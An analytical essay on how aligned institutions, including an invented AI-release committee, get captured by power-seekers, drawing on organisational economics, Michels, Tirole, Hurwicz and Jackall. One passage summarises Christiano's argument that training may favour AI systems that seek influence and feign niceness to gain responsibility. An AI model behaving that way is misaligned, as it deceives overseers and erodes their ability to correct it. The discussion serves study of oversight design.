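# Whether an aligned process can resist capture by power-seeking actors at every level

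## The question and the ideas behind it

Institutional capture is a lasting change in which an organisation comes to serve the people who control it instead of the purpose its founders gave it. Political scientists and economists have studied it in parties, trade unions, companies and states. It matters for artificial intelligence because a fairly small number of boards, agencies and research groups decide how to build and release very capable systems, and some of them were set up specifically to make those decisions for everyone's benefit. A good charter and well-meaning founders do not determine how such a body will behave ten years later. The question is whether it can keep serving its purpose when some of the people in it, or some of the AI systems working for it, care more about control than about that purpose.

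### A committee and its chairman

Suppose a government appoints nine people to decide when a powerful AI system is safe enough to release. All nine want to do the job well. Their charter gives them a modest reserve fund, two free days a month to read whatever they think important, and a rule that any three members can order an outside review. They elect one member as chairman.

The chairman offers to write the agendas, since nobody else wants the chore. In the third year the reserve pays for a small secretariat, whose staff answer to the chairman. Briefings take up the days set aside for reading. When a member retires, the chairman knows a suitable replacement, and the others are too busy to look for another. AI developers learn that they get a faster answer by calling the chairman than by writing to the committee. By the eighth year the secretariat uses an AI model to summarise the safety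 evidence, under instructions the chairman approved. One member is uneasy about a release and wants an outside review, but cannot find two colleagues who have read enough of the file to support it. After ten years the committee still meets, votes and publishes its reasons, and nobody has broken a rule, but it approves the releases that help the chairman stay in office and holds back the others.

The committee began as an aligned process, meaning a way of making decisions that serves the purpose people set it up for. A board, a vote, a research programme or a whole government can be one. The chairman became a power-seeking actor, meaning a person, group or AI system that puts gaining and keeping control ahead of the institution's purpose. Such a person can sincerely believe that the institution could not manage without them. The result was capture, though the committee kept its outward form,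 as captured institutions often do.

The reserve fund and the reading days were slack, meaning spare time, money, attention and freedom of action that no one is forced to use in a particular way. The right to order a review was a safeguard, which is any rule, right or habit that lets someone stop or reverse a takeover. Takeovers and safeguards both operate at levels, the layers where someone can make or block decisions. The levels run from the individual through the team, management, the board and the owners to the regulator and the state, and they include the AI systems that do the work. The chairman never changed the review rule in the charter, but the briefings made it useless at the individual level by using up the time of the members who would have had to invoke it.

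### Telling capture from other things

The losing side in any institution is tempted to call the winners power-hungry. That accusation alone proves little, and the accused person's own account should be considered as evidence too.

Many apparent power struggles are honest disagreements. *Content and process*, a 2023 review by Gaba and Joseph of research on conflict in organisations, describes a tradition that treats an organisation as a shifting coalition of people with different goals, whose conflicts never fully end. Airlines, for example, want both safety and profit, but these goals conflict in the short run because replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. A committee member who wants faster releases because delay also does harm is taking a side in this ordinary kind of conflict. In an honest disagreement, both sides can see the same evidence, and the losers keep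 their seats and can raise the matter again.

Incompetence is harder to rule out. A captured committee's mistakes tend to favor the same people, while a badly run committee's mistakes follow no such pattern and sometimes hurt its own chairman. Resistance to outside review is a weaker sign of capture, since people who are bad at their jobs also dislike inspection.

An institution may also change its purpose legitimately, if the people entitled to make the change do so openly, under a procedure that already existed, and give objectors a hearing. Legitimacy is harder to judge when a captured body follows the correct procedure to vote for a new purpose. An observer then has to ask who was entitled to a say, and whether those who stood to gain had already chosen the voters.

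A single decision cannot show whether an institution has been captured, because capture is a lasting change. A captured institution also behaves like a faithful one as long as its purpose and the interests of the people in control favor the same actions, so its behavior is informative when the two conflict. At other times, an observer can check whether anyone still uses the safeguards, whether information reaches members by more than one route, and what happens to people who object.

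### Slack, and why people want it

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March established slack as a concept in the study of organisations with a 1963 book on how firms make decisions. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013), a review of the research that followed, gives their definition of slack as the difference between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. Conventional economic theory puts this difference at zero in equilibrium, but even very successful firms keep some slack. Cyert and March thought that slack steadies a firm by absorbing the surplus in good years, so that people's expectations do not rise too fast, and by serving as an emergency reserve in bad years. Slack also pays for projects that a tight budget would rule out.

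Zvi Mowshowitz, an essayist, applied the word to individual lives in his 2017 essay "Slack", which defines it as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". *another look at slack*, a philosopher's later attempt to tighten the definition, starts from the puzzle of how a constraint could fail to bind. For example, a spending limit does not bind a committee that spends only half of what it is allowed. Mowshowitz argued that people with slack can refuse a bad bargain, plan for the long term and be honest without worrying how it looks. All of this applies to someone whose job is to say no to a release.

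In *slack gives you space to notice reflect on subtle things*, Raemon describes a conversation about whether it was wise for his team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong, to have taken on many difficult projects at once. John Wentworth suggested that the point of slack is to give people room to notice and think about subtle things. This bears on oversight because overseers who spend every day on emergencies may well miss a slow seizure of power, even though they will see a sudden one.

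The same freedom makes slack worth taking. Agency theorists, who study conflicts of interest between managers and owners, regard slack as waste that managers turn into nice offices, excess pay and unrelated acquisitions. Suzuki reports that they also worry that budgets and audits don't control slack well, because managers have so much discretion over it. Cash is the easiest kind to redirect, because spare staff and machinery already have a place in the operation, which limits what a newcomer can do with them. Taking slack is also easier politically, since seizing another department's budget makes an enemy at once, while people often thank someone who finds a use for an idle reserve or volunteers for an unwanted task.

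Slack also benefits people already in power. Gaba and Joseph describe it as a way for a ruling coalition to keep its position, since fewer people have a reason to fight when there is enough money for everyone's favourite project. The management scholar L. J. Bourgeois, in *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), noted that earlier writers had credited slack with both reducing conflict over goals and promoting political behaviour, usually without trying to measure slack. Later studies that measured it disagree. Suzuki found that some linked slack to more innovation, some linked it to less, and others found that it helped up to a point and then led to complacency.

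Slack can also disappear without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz observed that when colleagues give extra work to anyone with free time, everyone soon is busy or looks busy. An institution's exhaustion therefore doesn't prove that a power-seeker caused it. An institution also can't protect itself by eliminating all its slack, because its overseers would then have no time to oversee.

### Two accounts of how control drifts

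Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, gave the worry its best-known form in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, a mass party with democratic ideals, where rule by a few ought to have been hard to establish. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, Michels starts from the practical need for delegates, since ten thousand members cannot debate in one hall. At first the members control their delegates closely. Leagues of Italian farm workers elected a chief only by a four-fifths majority, and every member had to sign the representative's authority before wage talks could begin. Then the work becomes more technical, the delegates become full-time experts, and ordinary members can neither judge what they do nor replace them at short notice. Delegates who have served for some time come to regard the office as their personal property.

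Irreplaceable leaders can get their way by threatening to leave. In 1864 a member named Vahlteich proposed changing the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, said he would leave unless the association protected him from such friction, and it expelled Vahlteich. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after a quarrel with their rank and file over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them, which left the deputies stronger than before.

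Michels summarized his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy. The law does not require bad leaders. Michels thought that a resignation strengthened a leader's position whether or not the leader intended it. He did see ambition lower in the party, where secure and influential posts drew the most talented members into the bureaucracy and so deprived any opposition of its likely leaders. He doubted that rules could prevent this, writing that "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders". He placed his limited hope in education and in the few people who never stop asking why an institution is as it is.

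Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) credits Michels with sharp insights into bureaucracy but judges his iron law seriously flawed. Other critics complain that he neither defined oligarchy clearly nor said what evidence would refute him. One counterexample is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union whose working internal democracy Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described in the 1950s. A strong tendency toward oligarchy, with exceptions, is easier to defend than an iron law, and it lets researchers ask what the exceptions had in common.

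Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general mechanism in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some patterns tend to expand their own influence; his examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large system, it will tend to take up more and more of that system unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back. This doesn't require a conspiracy, because the patterns an observer finds later are the ones that are good at spreading.

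Christiano's main concern was machine learning, in which training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI system that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well too, because a good score is how it gets influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Efforts to suppress influence-seekers, which Christiano called immune systems, work only while the people running them understand more than the influence-seekers do. If humans fall behind, they must automate the immune system, and the automated version is subject to the same pressure toward influence-seeking. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would by default. One reassuring possibility was that training would arrive at systems that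 do roughly the right thing before any were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If Michels was right, replacing the leaders achieves little, because their successors will become just as indispensable. Screening is more likely to help under Christiano's argument, provided that the people or machines doing it can detect convincing pretense.

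### Three claims

Together these ideas make an argument in three parts, any of which could be false while the others hold.

The first claim is that power-seekers tend to rise. People who put control first spend their effort on getting it, through private lobbying, withholding information and other office politics, while their colleagues spend theirs on the work. Institutions whose leaders had sought control no harder than those who lost would be evidence against the claim. This is difficult to judge in hindsight, because whoever ends up in charge seems to have planned it.

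The second claim is that power-seekers also consume slack. They use spare money, time and goodwill to secure their position, which leaves less for the institution's purpose and for anyone who might check them. If the claim is right, control should spread first through uncommitted resources, and the overseers should grow busier as it spreads. A takeover would count against the claim if the institution had no slack to begin with, or if competition or overwork had used up the slack before any power-seeker arrived.

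The third claim is that a safeguard at one level can be bypassed from another. Even if the government gave the invented committee a stricter charter, the chairman could still work through the secretariat below it or friendly ministers above it. Adding safeguards at more levels helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event or pressure disables several protections at once. Overwork did this to the committee, because members too busy to read the files were also too busy to look for a new colleague. A safeguard that held at one level without help from the others would be evidence against the strong form of the claim. Repair, the return of a captured institution to its purpose by its own members or by outsiders, is possible even after every safeguard inside the institution has failed, if someone at another level still has the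 power to step in.

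## Why protecting one level may not be enough

The damage power-seekers do depends on factors such as how much faster they rise than their colleagues and how often someone rescues a captured institution. Five small models assign numbers to these factors. Their inputs, like a 5% share of power-seekers among new recruits, are illustrative rather than measured, so the results that matter are those that change a lot when an input changes slightly.

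### Promotion

Suppose that 5% of the people in an organisation's lowest rank are power-seekers, that the organisation fills every higher post from the rank below, and that a power-seeker is k times as likely as a colleague to win a given promotion. The odds that a power-seeker holds a post then grow by a factor of k with each rank. They start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. If k is 2, five promotions raise them to 32 to 19, so power-seekers hold about 63% of the posts at the top.

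| k | Power-seekers' share of posts after five promotions | Average number on a board of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2.6 |
| 2.0 | 63% | 5.6 |

The effect mostly disappears as k nears 1. If power-seekers are 20% more likely than others to win each promotion (k = 1.2), a board chosen this way would have one such member on average, but if they are twice as likely (k = 2), they would hold a majority. The claim that power-seekers dominate the top of institutions therefore depends on the size of k, which researchers would have to measure separately for companies, ministries and volunteer projects.

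A low k is less reassuring than it seems, because a single power-seeker may be enough. The chairman of the invented release committee, for example, had no allies at the start. Even if promotion is entirely neutral and 5% of candidates are power-seekers, a board of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one.

The model assumes that k is the same at every level, which is probably wrong. It may shrink near the top, where the remaining candidates are all good at winning promotions, or grow once power-seekers choose whom to promote. If an organisation consults candidates' former subordinates when deciding promotions, k might even fall below 1. The model also assumes that people never change. If long service makes people possessive of an office, as Michels thought, the share of power-seekers at the top would exceed 5% even if k were 1.

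### Competition for slack

Once in position, power-seekers compete with each other, and the competition itself uses up resources. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the study of such struggles to the economists Gordon Tullock, in 1967 and 1980, and Anne Krueger, in 1974. Both wrote about rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain a privilege instead of producing something. In one of Corchón's examples, two political parties buy advertising, and each party's chance of winning office equals its share of all the advertising bought.

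Tullock's contest applies this rule to any number of rivals. Suppose the prize is worth V. A rival who spends x while the others together spend Y has an expected gain of Vx/(x + Y), but loses x whatever the outcome. The rival does best to keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to the expected gain, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n rivals are alike, then Y = (n − 1)x, and each spends V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two rivals and 90% for ten.

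Suppose an agency has 90 spare staff days a year and three department heads want them. Each spends 20 days lobbying, so the contest uses 60 days to allocate 90. A colleague who wants the time for reading safety reports gets none of it if she doesn't lobby. If she lobbies on equal terms with the others, she has a one-in-four chance of getting it, but the total spent on lobbying rises to 67.5 days, so her attempt to protect the spare time leaves the agency with less of it.

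She would probably not be competing on equal terms anyway. Each rival's chance of winning is proportional to how much they value the prize, so someone who values control three times as much as their rival wins three times in four. The odds are the same if both value it equally but one gets three times as much effect from each hour of effort, for example because he has better AI tools.

People in laboratory contests often spend more than the formula predicts, while real lobbyists spend surprisingly little compared with what they stand to gain, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Overconfidence is one possible reason for the overspending. Sekeris (2025) studied contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort, and found that this overconfidence always attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is high relative to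 the number of players, increasing it makes them spend less. Field evidence is thin. *Rent Seeking*, a paper on the social cost of these contests, notes that they also occur outside government, for example in universities, and that the losses are hard to measure partly because people deny that any contest took place.

In the model, all the effort is wasted, which overstates the loss where rivals compete by doing good work. Another assumption is that rivals can compete for the slack. If a charter reserves two reading days a month and lets nobody reassign them, rivals can't compete for those days, but the members can't use them for an emergency either.

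### Bribing the supervisor

An obvious response to both problems is to appoint someone to watch. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1986, examines what happens when the watcher can be bribed. In its model, a principal, such as a legislature, employs a supervisor to find out the truth about an agent, such as a company. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence against the agent and then has to choose between reporting it and hiding it in exchange for a bribe.

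Suppose an AI company would gain $10 million if an inspector kept quiet about a fault in its new system. It would pay a bribe of up to that amount. The bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the company, because he has to disguise it and may not be able to spend it freely. If half the value is lost, the largest bribe is worth $5 million to him, so the company can't profitably bribe him if he earns more than $5 million for reporting the fault. In general, the reward for reporting has to exceed tG, where G is the company's gain from silence and t is the fraction of a bribe's value that survives the transfer. If one inspection in ten turns up such a fault, the rewards cost whoever funds them about $500,000 per inspection on average.

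The condition can fail even when everyone knows about it, because the principal may not have the money to meet it. *The microeconomics of corruption* (Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo, 2016) reviews thirty years of work on such models. Tirole originally found that a principal always does best by preventing the bribe entirely, but later researchers found exceptions. When the principal can't tell which supervisors are corruptible, tolerating some corruption may be cheaper than paying every supervisor enough to resist. Tolerating bribery can also be the lesser evil if supervisors can forge evidence, since a forger can extort money from innocent companies. *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion* (Faure-Grimaud, 2005) shows that prevention is even more expensive when supervisors dislike risk.

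Principals can also work on the other side of the inequality by lowering t, which means making corrupt bargains harder to keep. Neither party to a bribe can sue the other for breaking the deal, so an official may take the money and do nothing. Burguet and colleagues describe how people get around this, for instance by dealing with each other repeatedly or by holding evidence that would incriminate the other side. A policy of leniency for whoever confesses first can backfire, because it makes the threat to confess believable and so helps enforce the bargain.

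Lowering G means giving the agent less to gain. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), concluded that organisations should respond to the risk of capture by reducing the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. That is hard with advanced AI, where a decision about one release could be worth billions.

Bribes needn't involve cash. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2020) models a firm that may prefer to offer a regulator a lucrative future job, because a hire, unlike a hidden payment, is a public signal. A power-seeker inside an institution has a further advantage over an outside company because he can offer the institution's own jobs and budgets. The chairman of the release committee could reward a helpful colleague with a seat for a friend, without giving up anything of his own. The principal would then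 be competing with rewards drawn from its own spare resources.

### Guarding the guardians

If every supervisor needs another supervisor, no finite number of them is enough. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who will guard the guardians. The economist Leonid Hurwicz tried to answer him in his Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

Hurwicz distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game" people actually play, which includes breaking the rules. Economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing when no participant gains by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz objected that this compares only legal strategies, when someone may still gain by breaking the rules. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them in the true game. This depends partly on what everyone else is doing, because a normally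 law-abiding person may lose out by staying honest among cheats.

Hurwicz's answer to the regress was that the chain of guardians can stop at anyone who both wants to uphold the rules and has enough power or respect to make others do so. He called such people intervenors and thought they were rare but real, giving certain judges as an example. The chain can also stop at voters, since citizens who suffer from police corruption can vote out elected supervisors who ignore it. Three guards can even watch each other in a circle, so that each is watched by another.

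Self-interest is sometimes enough to make officials stop corruption, even if they aren't unusually virtuous. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own superiors. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

These answers hold only under certain conditions, several of which Hurwicz admitted. The circle works only if watching produces honesty, and guard 3 may hesitate to report guard 2 if guard 1, who reports on guard 3, is guard 2's friend. Voters need free elections and must be angry enough to act. The United States never effectively enforced Prohibition, its ban on alcohol, and Hurwicz took this as a sign that some rules can't be implemented in a society whose members don't share the goal. He showed that the regress isn't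 inevitable, but not how to avoid it in any particular institution.

A more mechanical answer is to test the watcher. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) imagines a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check the till against the bills each night. Ann can't tell whether he counts. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he will always report one, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So she sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the till matches the bills.

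The payments have to reflect how rare the tests are. Suppose Ann runs a test one night in ten. In David Rahman's scheme, a correct report on a test night would pay ten times the cost to Bob of counting, and a correct report on any other night would pay about 1.1 times that cost. If Bob counts, he earns twice the cost of his effort on average. If he guesses, he earns half as much, whichever guess he makes, but saves the effort, so counting and guessing leave him equally well off. Higher payments make counting the better choice. Rahman points to real versions of the scheme, including American airport security, where the authorities add images of bombs to baggage inspectors' screens. A regulator could test a safety inspector in the same way by submitting an AI system with a planted fault.

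Secret testing is vulnerable to collusion. If someone tells Bob which nights are tests, he gets paid without counting anything. Secret testing is useful against a lazy supervisor but much less useful if the supervisor has friends in the office that designs the tests.

### Several levels at once

Suppose an institution has five levels, and each has a 90% chance of resisting takeover during some period. The whole institution's chance of resisting depends on how the levels are connected.

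In one arrangement, capturing any single level is enough to capture the institution. This is the case if the staff, managers, board, owners and regulator could each divert the institution alone, or if an attacker can pick whichever level is weakest. All five levels then have to hold. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of capture. Making one level perfectly secure raises the chance of holding only to about 66%.

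In the opposite arrangement, every level has a veto, so a takeover has to defeat all five. If the levels fail independently, the chance of a takeover is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

That figure isn't credible, because failures at different levels are almost never independent. With an added 2% chance of a common-cause failure across all five levels, the chance of capture rises to 0.02001, about two thousand times higher. Almost all of that risk comes from the common cause, so halving its probability would about halve the risk, while halving the failure rate of every level would make almost no difference.

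Extra levels also soon add little protection. With the same 2% common cause, two levels leave a 2.98% chance of capture, three leave 2.10%, and four leave 2.01%. A fifth lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An institution with three reasonably good safeguards should usually stop adding more and look for what the existing ones have in common. They may all depend on the same donor or get their information from the same secretariat. If five sets of overseers read summaries by the same AI model, whoever controls its instructions can mislead all of them.

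Real institutions mix the two arrangements. A board may have a veto over releases, while a single engineer could copy a valuable system and take it elsewhere. A person attempting a takeover will look for decisions where controlling one level is enough.

Vetoes make takeover very difficult, but they also make repair unreliable. If all five levels must agree before anyone can remove a captured official, one captured level can block the removal. If each level has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five can agree is again 59%.

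### Capture and repair over time

The last model follows institutions over many years. Suppose that each year power-seeking actors capture a fraction c of the faithful institutions, and a fraction r of the captured ones return to their purpose. The captured share stabilizes at c/(c + r), where as many institutions return each year as are captured.

If the yearly capture rate c is 0.02 and the yearly recovery rate r is 0.2, an institution lasts 50 years on average before capture, and a capture lasts five. In the long run, about 9% of institutions are captured at any time. Out of 100 institutions, a little under two are newly captured each year and the same number recover. If r drops to 0.01 and c stays the same, a capture lasts a century on average and the long-run captured share rises to 67%.

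Better prevention could bring the share back to 9%, but only by cutting the yearly capture rate from 2% to 0.1%. Repair matters so much because captured institutions accumulate when it is slow. If repair becomes impossible, every institution is eventually captured, no matter how rare capture is. The most dangerous captures are therefore the ones that disable repair. A corrupt official who appoints the auditors, closes the records or decides who may vote lowers the repair rate r, which makes him more dangerous than one who steals more money but leaves auditors and voters able to remove him.

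This kind of damage is easy to miss early on. Starting with no captured institutions, only about 17% are captured after ten years in the slow-repair case, compared with 8% in the fast-repair case. The difference is still moderate at that point, even though the two systems are moving toward very different levels of capture.

The model's main simplification is that it treats c and r as fixed. Repairers are people in courts, ministries and newspapers, and some of them may be captured too. Burguet and colleagues describe research that treats corruption and the rule of law as two self-reinforcing states of a society, because corrupt behavior is more rewarding when more people engage in it. A society in the corrupt state would have a higher c and a lower r, and a small improvement in either might not be enough to move it out of that state.

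### Two opposed views

*Institutions Cannot Restrain Dark-Triad AI Exploitation*, excerpts from notes by the writer Forrest Landry, takes the pessimistic side. "Dark triad" is psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Landry argues that business leaders who have learned to do whatever it takes to climb will find AI an ideal tool, and that their competitors will have to use it too, to keep up. He thinks officials who want to regulate them face too many complicated problems at once. The industry's lobbyists, he says, know more, have more money and use the technology themselves, and some may become policy makers.

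The text is more moderate than its title. Landry says governments cannot prevent predatory uses of AI with the governance structures "currently in place", but he calls for new ones that would be inherently resistant to corruption, which leaves open the possibility of a design that works. He gives no rates, and he supports the claim about regulators mainly by saying that it fits nearly all historical precedent.

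His argument works only if k is well above 1, so that ruthless people reach the top in large numbers, and if they get more out of each unit of effort than their opponents, as in the unequal version of Tullock's contest. A common cause would also have to overload regulators at every level of government, because otherwise one agency with enough time and expertise could stop what the others missed. This last assumption is the most plausible, since the technology changes quickly for everyone, but it is also the one that more money and staff could do the most to change.

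Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered a more hopeful view in a 2024 personal essay, arguing that the world has strong defences against attempts to gain power. His subject was the AI safety community, which he called structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, such as raising large sums and placing people in government. He stressed that he was not judging whether its members are selfish or mistaken. The community had met with hostile journalism, criticism of its billionaire donors and a rival movement for open-source AI.

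Ngo thought these reactions made sense. People often invent good reasons for seizing power after deciding to do it, so outsiders do well to judge more by who gains power than by stated motives. But a defence that ignores motives will also catch people who mean well. Suppose it catches 80% of power-seekers and wrongly catches 20% of everyone else. If 5% of the people gaining influence are power-seekers, only about 17% of those caught will be power-seekers. If the share is 63%, as at the top of the promotion ladder with k = 2, about 87% will be. Public suspicion is therefore a fairly good guide only where selection for power-seeking is strong.

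The hopeful view depends on r being high and on the outside world failing independently of the institution. Ngo's examples show that backlash happens, but bad press falls far short of removing anyone from control. He described the companies trying to build human-level AI as strongly power-seeking and widely distrusted, yet they have kept growing. Backlash also depends on what people can see, and outsiders would not have seen the chairman writing the release committee's agendas.

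Ngo expected the contest to get harder as more people realised that control over AI is a great source of power, because those who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in. He advised people working on safety to care more about legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from concentrating. He also advised them to value general competence in decision-makers over agreement with safety concerns. In the models' terms, he expected c to rise, and legitimacy is a way to keep outsiders willing to help with repair.

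Landry and Ngo disagree less than they first seem to. Landry is mostly concerned with regulators who are short of time, and Ngo with a wider public that notices and resents a grab for power. A government could have both at once. Whether capture lasted would then depend on whether the public could act on what it noticed, for example through an election or a court case.

### What it costs to guard every level

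Safeguards use up some of the slack they are supposed to protect, because they delay decisions and block some good proposals. If five levels must approve each release in turn and each takes two weeks, a decision takes ten weeks. If each level independently refuses 5% of good proposals by mistake, about 23% of them fail. An institution that has to respond to a dangerous AI system within days can't work like this. Its staff will be tempted to create an emergency procedure that skips most of the levels, and that procedure then becomes the obvious target for capture.

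Requiring three of the five levels to agree, instead of all of them, avoids much of the problem. With the same failure rates, and ignoring common causes, the chance that three or more levels are captured is about 0.9%, and mistaken refusals block only about one good proposal in a thousand. That chance of capture is far higher than 0.00001, but the lower figure was never realistic, and a single captured level can no longer prevent a repair. However, the levels aren't interchangeable, since a team of engineers, for example, can't do a court's job.

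Overseers need time to read, their own staff, and enough pay to make bribes unattractive. Secret tests use resources too. In another of Rahman's examples, the owner loses some work by occasionally telling a worker to do nothing as a check on the supervisor. A new oversight body also has a budget and several senior posts, which give power-seekers something else to compete for.

*Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011) compares large public bureaucracies, where decisions are centralised at the top, with private firms, and argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and the workers below them. Discretion is a kind of slack, so removing all slack to stop one form of capture could encourage another.

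On these numbers, an institution with little spare capacity should first build two or three safeguards that don't share money, staff or information. It should then make sure that outsiders can still repair it, for example through records that its leaders can't close and a procedure for removing them that they can't block.

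## Large corporations and the managers who rise in them

The promotion model leaves open how large an advantage power-seekers have in a real organisation. In the 1980s the American sociologist Robert Jackall asked corporate managers what gets people promoted. His book *Moral Mazes* (1988) draws on extensive interviews with managers at every level of a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations agency, whose names he changed. *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), his later summary, adds that he gathered material at 36 other corporations, which eventually refused him full access, and studied 18 whistleblowers in 13 large organisations.

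Jackall's sample is small and uneven. In 1988, Kirkus Reviews called the book's evidence "longer on depth than breadth". Nobody knows how the firms that refused access differed from those that let Jackall in, and whistleblowers tend to come from places where something has already gone wrong. The book is better evidence of how a certain kind of company works than of how common that kind is.

### What gets a manager promoted

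The chemical company, which Jackall calls Alchemy, had 25 grades of staff. Its managers thought the turning point came at grade 13, which put a person in the top 8.5% of management. From there on, colleagues assumed that everyone was competent, and about equally so. Managers who regularly missed profit targets did not last, but even those who always met them did not rise if they lacked social skills. Managers with the right social skills could miss a target now and then and still rise.

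The social skills were mostly ways of making other managers comfortable. Ambitious people worked long hours where others could see them, stayed cheerful, kept their convictions to themselves and protected their bosses from surprises. A reputation for brilliance was dangerous because it made a person seem threatening. A manager also needed a patron higher up, who arranged chances to impress the right people and expected loyalty in return.

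Patronage mattered most in a reorganisation. In 1979 Alchemy's parent company got a new chief executive, who chose new presidents for all five of its businesses. Alchemy's new president, whom Jackall calls Smith, put former associates into nearly every important post. The first year went well, and Smith promised too much for the second, just as a recession began. When it was clear Alchemy would reach only 60% of its profit target, Smith fired a few general managers from an old division and kept his own job.

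All this supports the claim that power-seekers rise, but the system favored loyalty and conformity, so an openly power-hungry manager would have done badly in it. The system also changed people. In an interview with the management scholar Hervé Laroche (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), Jackall stressed that managers voluntarily mould themselves to the company's expectations because they want the rewards. A company like Alchemy could therefore end up with top managers who put advancement first, even if hardly anyone did when they joined.

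### Credit goes up and blame goes down

Jackall found that bosses pushed details down to subordinates and took credit for the results. An Alchemy executive said he avoided giving exact instructions because if he told someone what to do and it failed, he lost the right to complain. Vague orders also spared senior people from knowing how their subordinates had met a target.

One episode shows how far blame could be shifted. Before the energy crisis of the 1970s, Alchemy's parent company had signed a long-term contract to supply natural gas from a storage depot. When prices soared, it still had to sell gas for 20 cents a unit when the market price was $2. The new chief executive wanted the depot off the books quickly. A subordinate found a buyer who would take over the contract, and in exchange the company agreed to buy gas for its own plants from that buyer at grossly inflated prices. This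 moved the loss from the capital accounts, which Wall Street was watching, to operating expenses.

A reorganisation several levels down then put a newly appointed vice-president in charge of the plants that bought the expensive gas. His division lost money steadily. Others judged him the same regardless of where the loss came from, and he eventually resigned to "pursue new opportunities".

Jackall told Laroche that big corporations had no system at all for tracking credit or blame, so managers who moved on quickly could leave their mistakes behind. Companies could have prevented this by recording who made which decision. Some managers "milked" a plant, as their colleagues called it, by skimping on maintenance, reporting higher profits and getting promoted before the machinery failed. They advanced their careers by using up the slack that a maintenance budget provides. The successor who had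 to pay for repairs looked wasteful by comparison.

The most expensive case of neglect involved a coke battery, a row of ovens that bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. No manager wanted to take responsibility for replacing it, so they kept patching it until it failed completely. Surfing Complexity's *Prussia meets Versailles* (2022), a review of the book, puts the cost of replacement, environmental violations and lawsuits at over $100 million in 1979 dollars. A column in the trade magazine America's Network (1999) describes a $6 million maintenance job that became a $150 million disaster. At those prices, the repair was worth doing if it reduced the chance of failure by even 6 percentage points. But for a manager who expected to move on in two years, the whole $6 million would have counted against his own results, while his successor would have received most of the benefit.

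This was a form of capture, because the company served these managers' careers better than it served its owners, and the people who understood the problem best had the strongest reasons to keep quiet. Yet none of the managers seized anything, and most probably thought of themselves as sensible people.

### Competition that leaves nothing over

Zvi Mowshowitz based a long series, Immoral Mazes, on Jackall's book. The series ran from December 2019 to February 2020, ending with *Mazes Sequence Roundup*. It adds an explanation of why managers give up so much.

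Mowshowitz's argument starts from the economists' idea of perfect competition, in which rivals undercut each other until nobody makes a profit and a firm that spends anything on other goals fails. Most real markets are less competitive than this, which gives firms some slack to pursue other goals. Mowshowitz argued that competition among middle managers can be even fiercer than perfect competition, and called this super-perfect competition. Each senior post has many able candidates, and there is no reliable way to tell whose work is better. The candidates compete instead by showing how much they will sacrifice for the company, so anyone who won't give up family time or their scruples about a bad decision is at a disadvantage.

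Jackall describes how the new chief executive of Alchemy's parent company arrived at headquarters at 6:30 one morning, found nobody there, and left notes on his top executives' desks asking them to call him when they got in. Since he usually stayed well into the evening, the notes added several hours to everyone's working day. Managers at the companies Jackall studied commonly spent 12 to 14 hours a day at the office, much of it on informal conversation and other social rituals. That schedule leaves an executive little time to read, for example, an engineer's report about an old coke battery.

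Mowshowitz also described a test of loyalty that he called motive ambiguity. If a manager does something useful that also pleases the boss, the boss can't tell whether the manager did it to be useful or to please. Doing something wasteful or harmful at the boss's request is clearer proof of loyalty. Where bosses choose people this way, being willing to do such things helps a manager get promoted.

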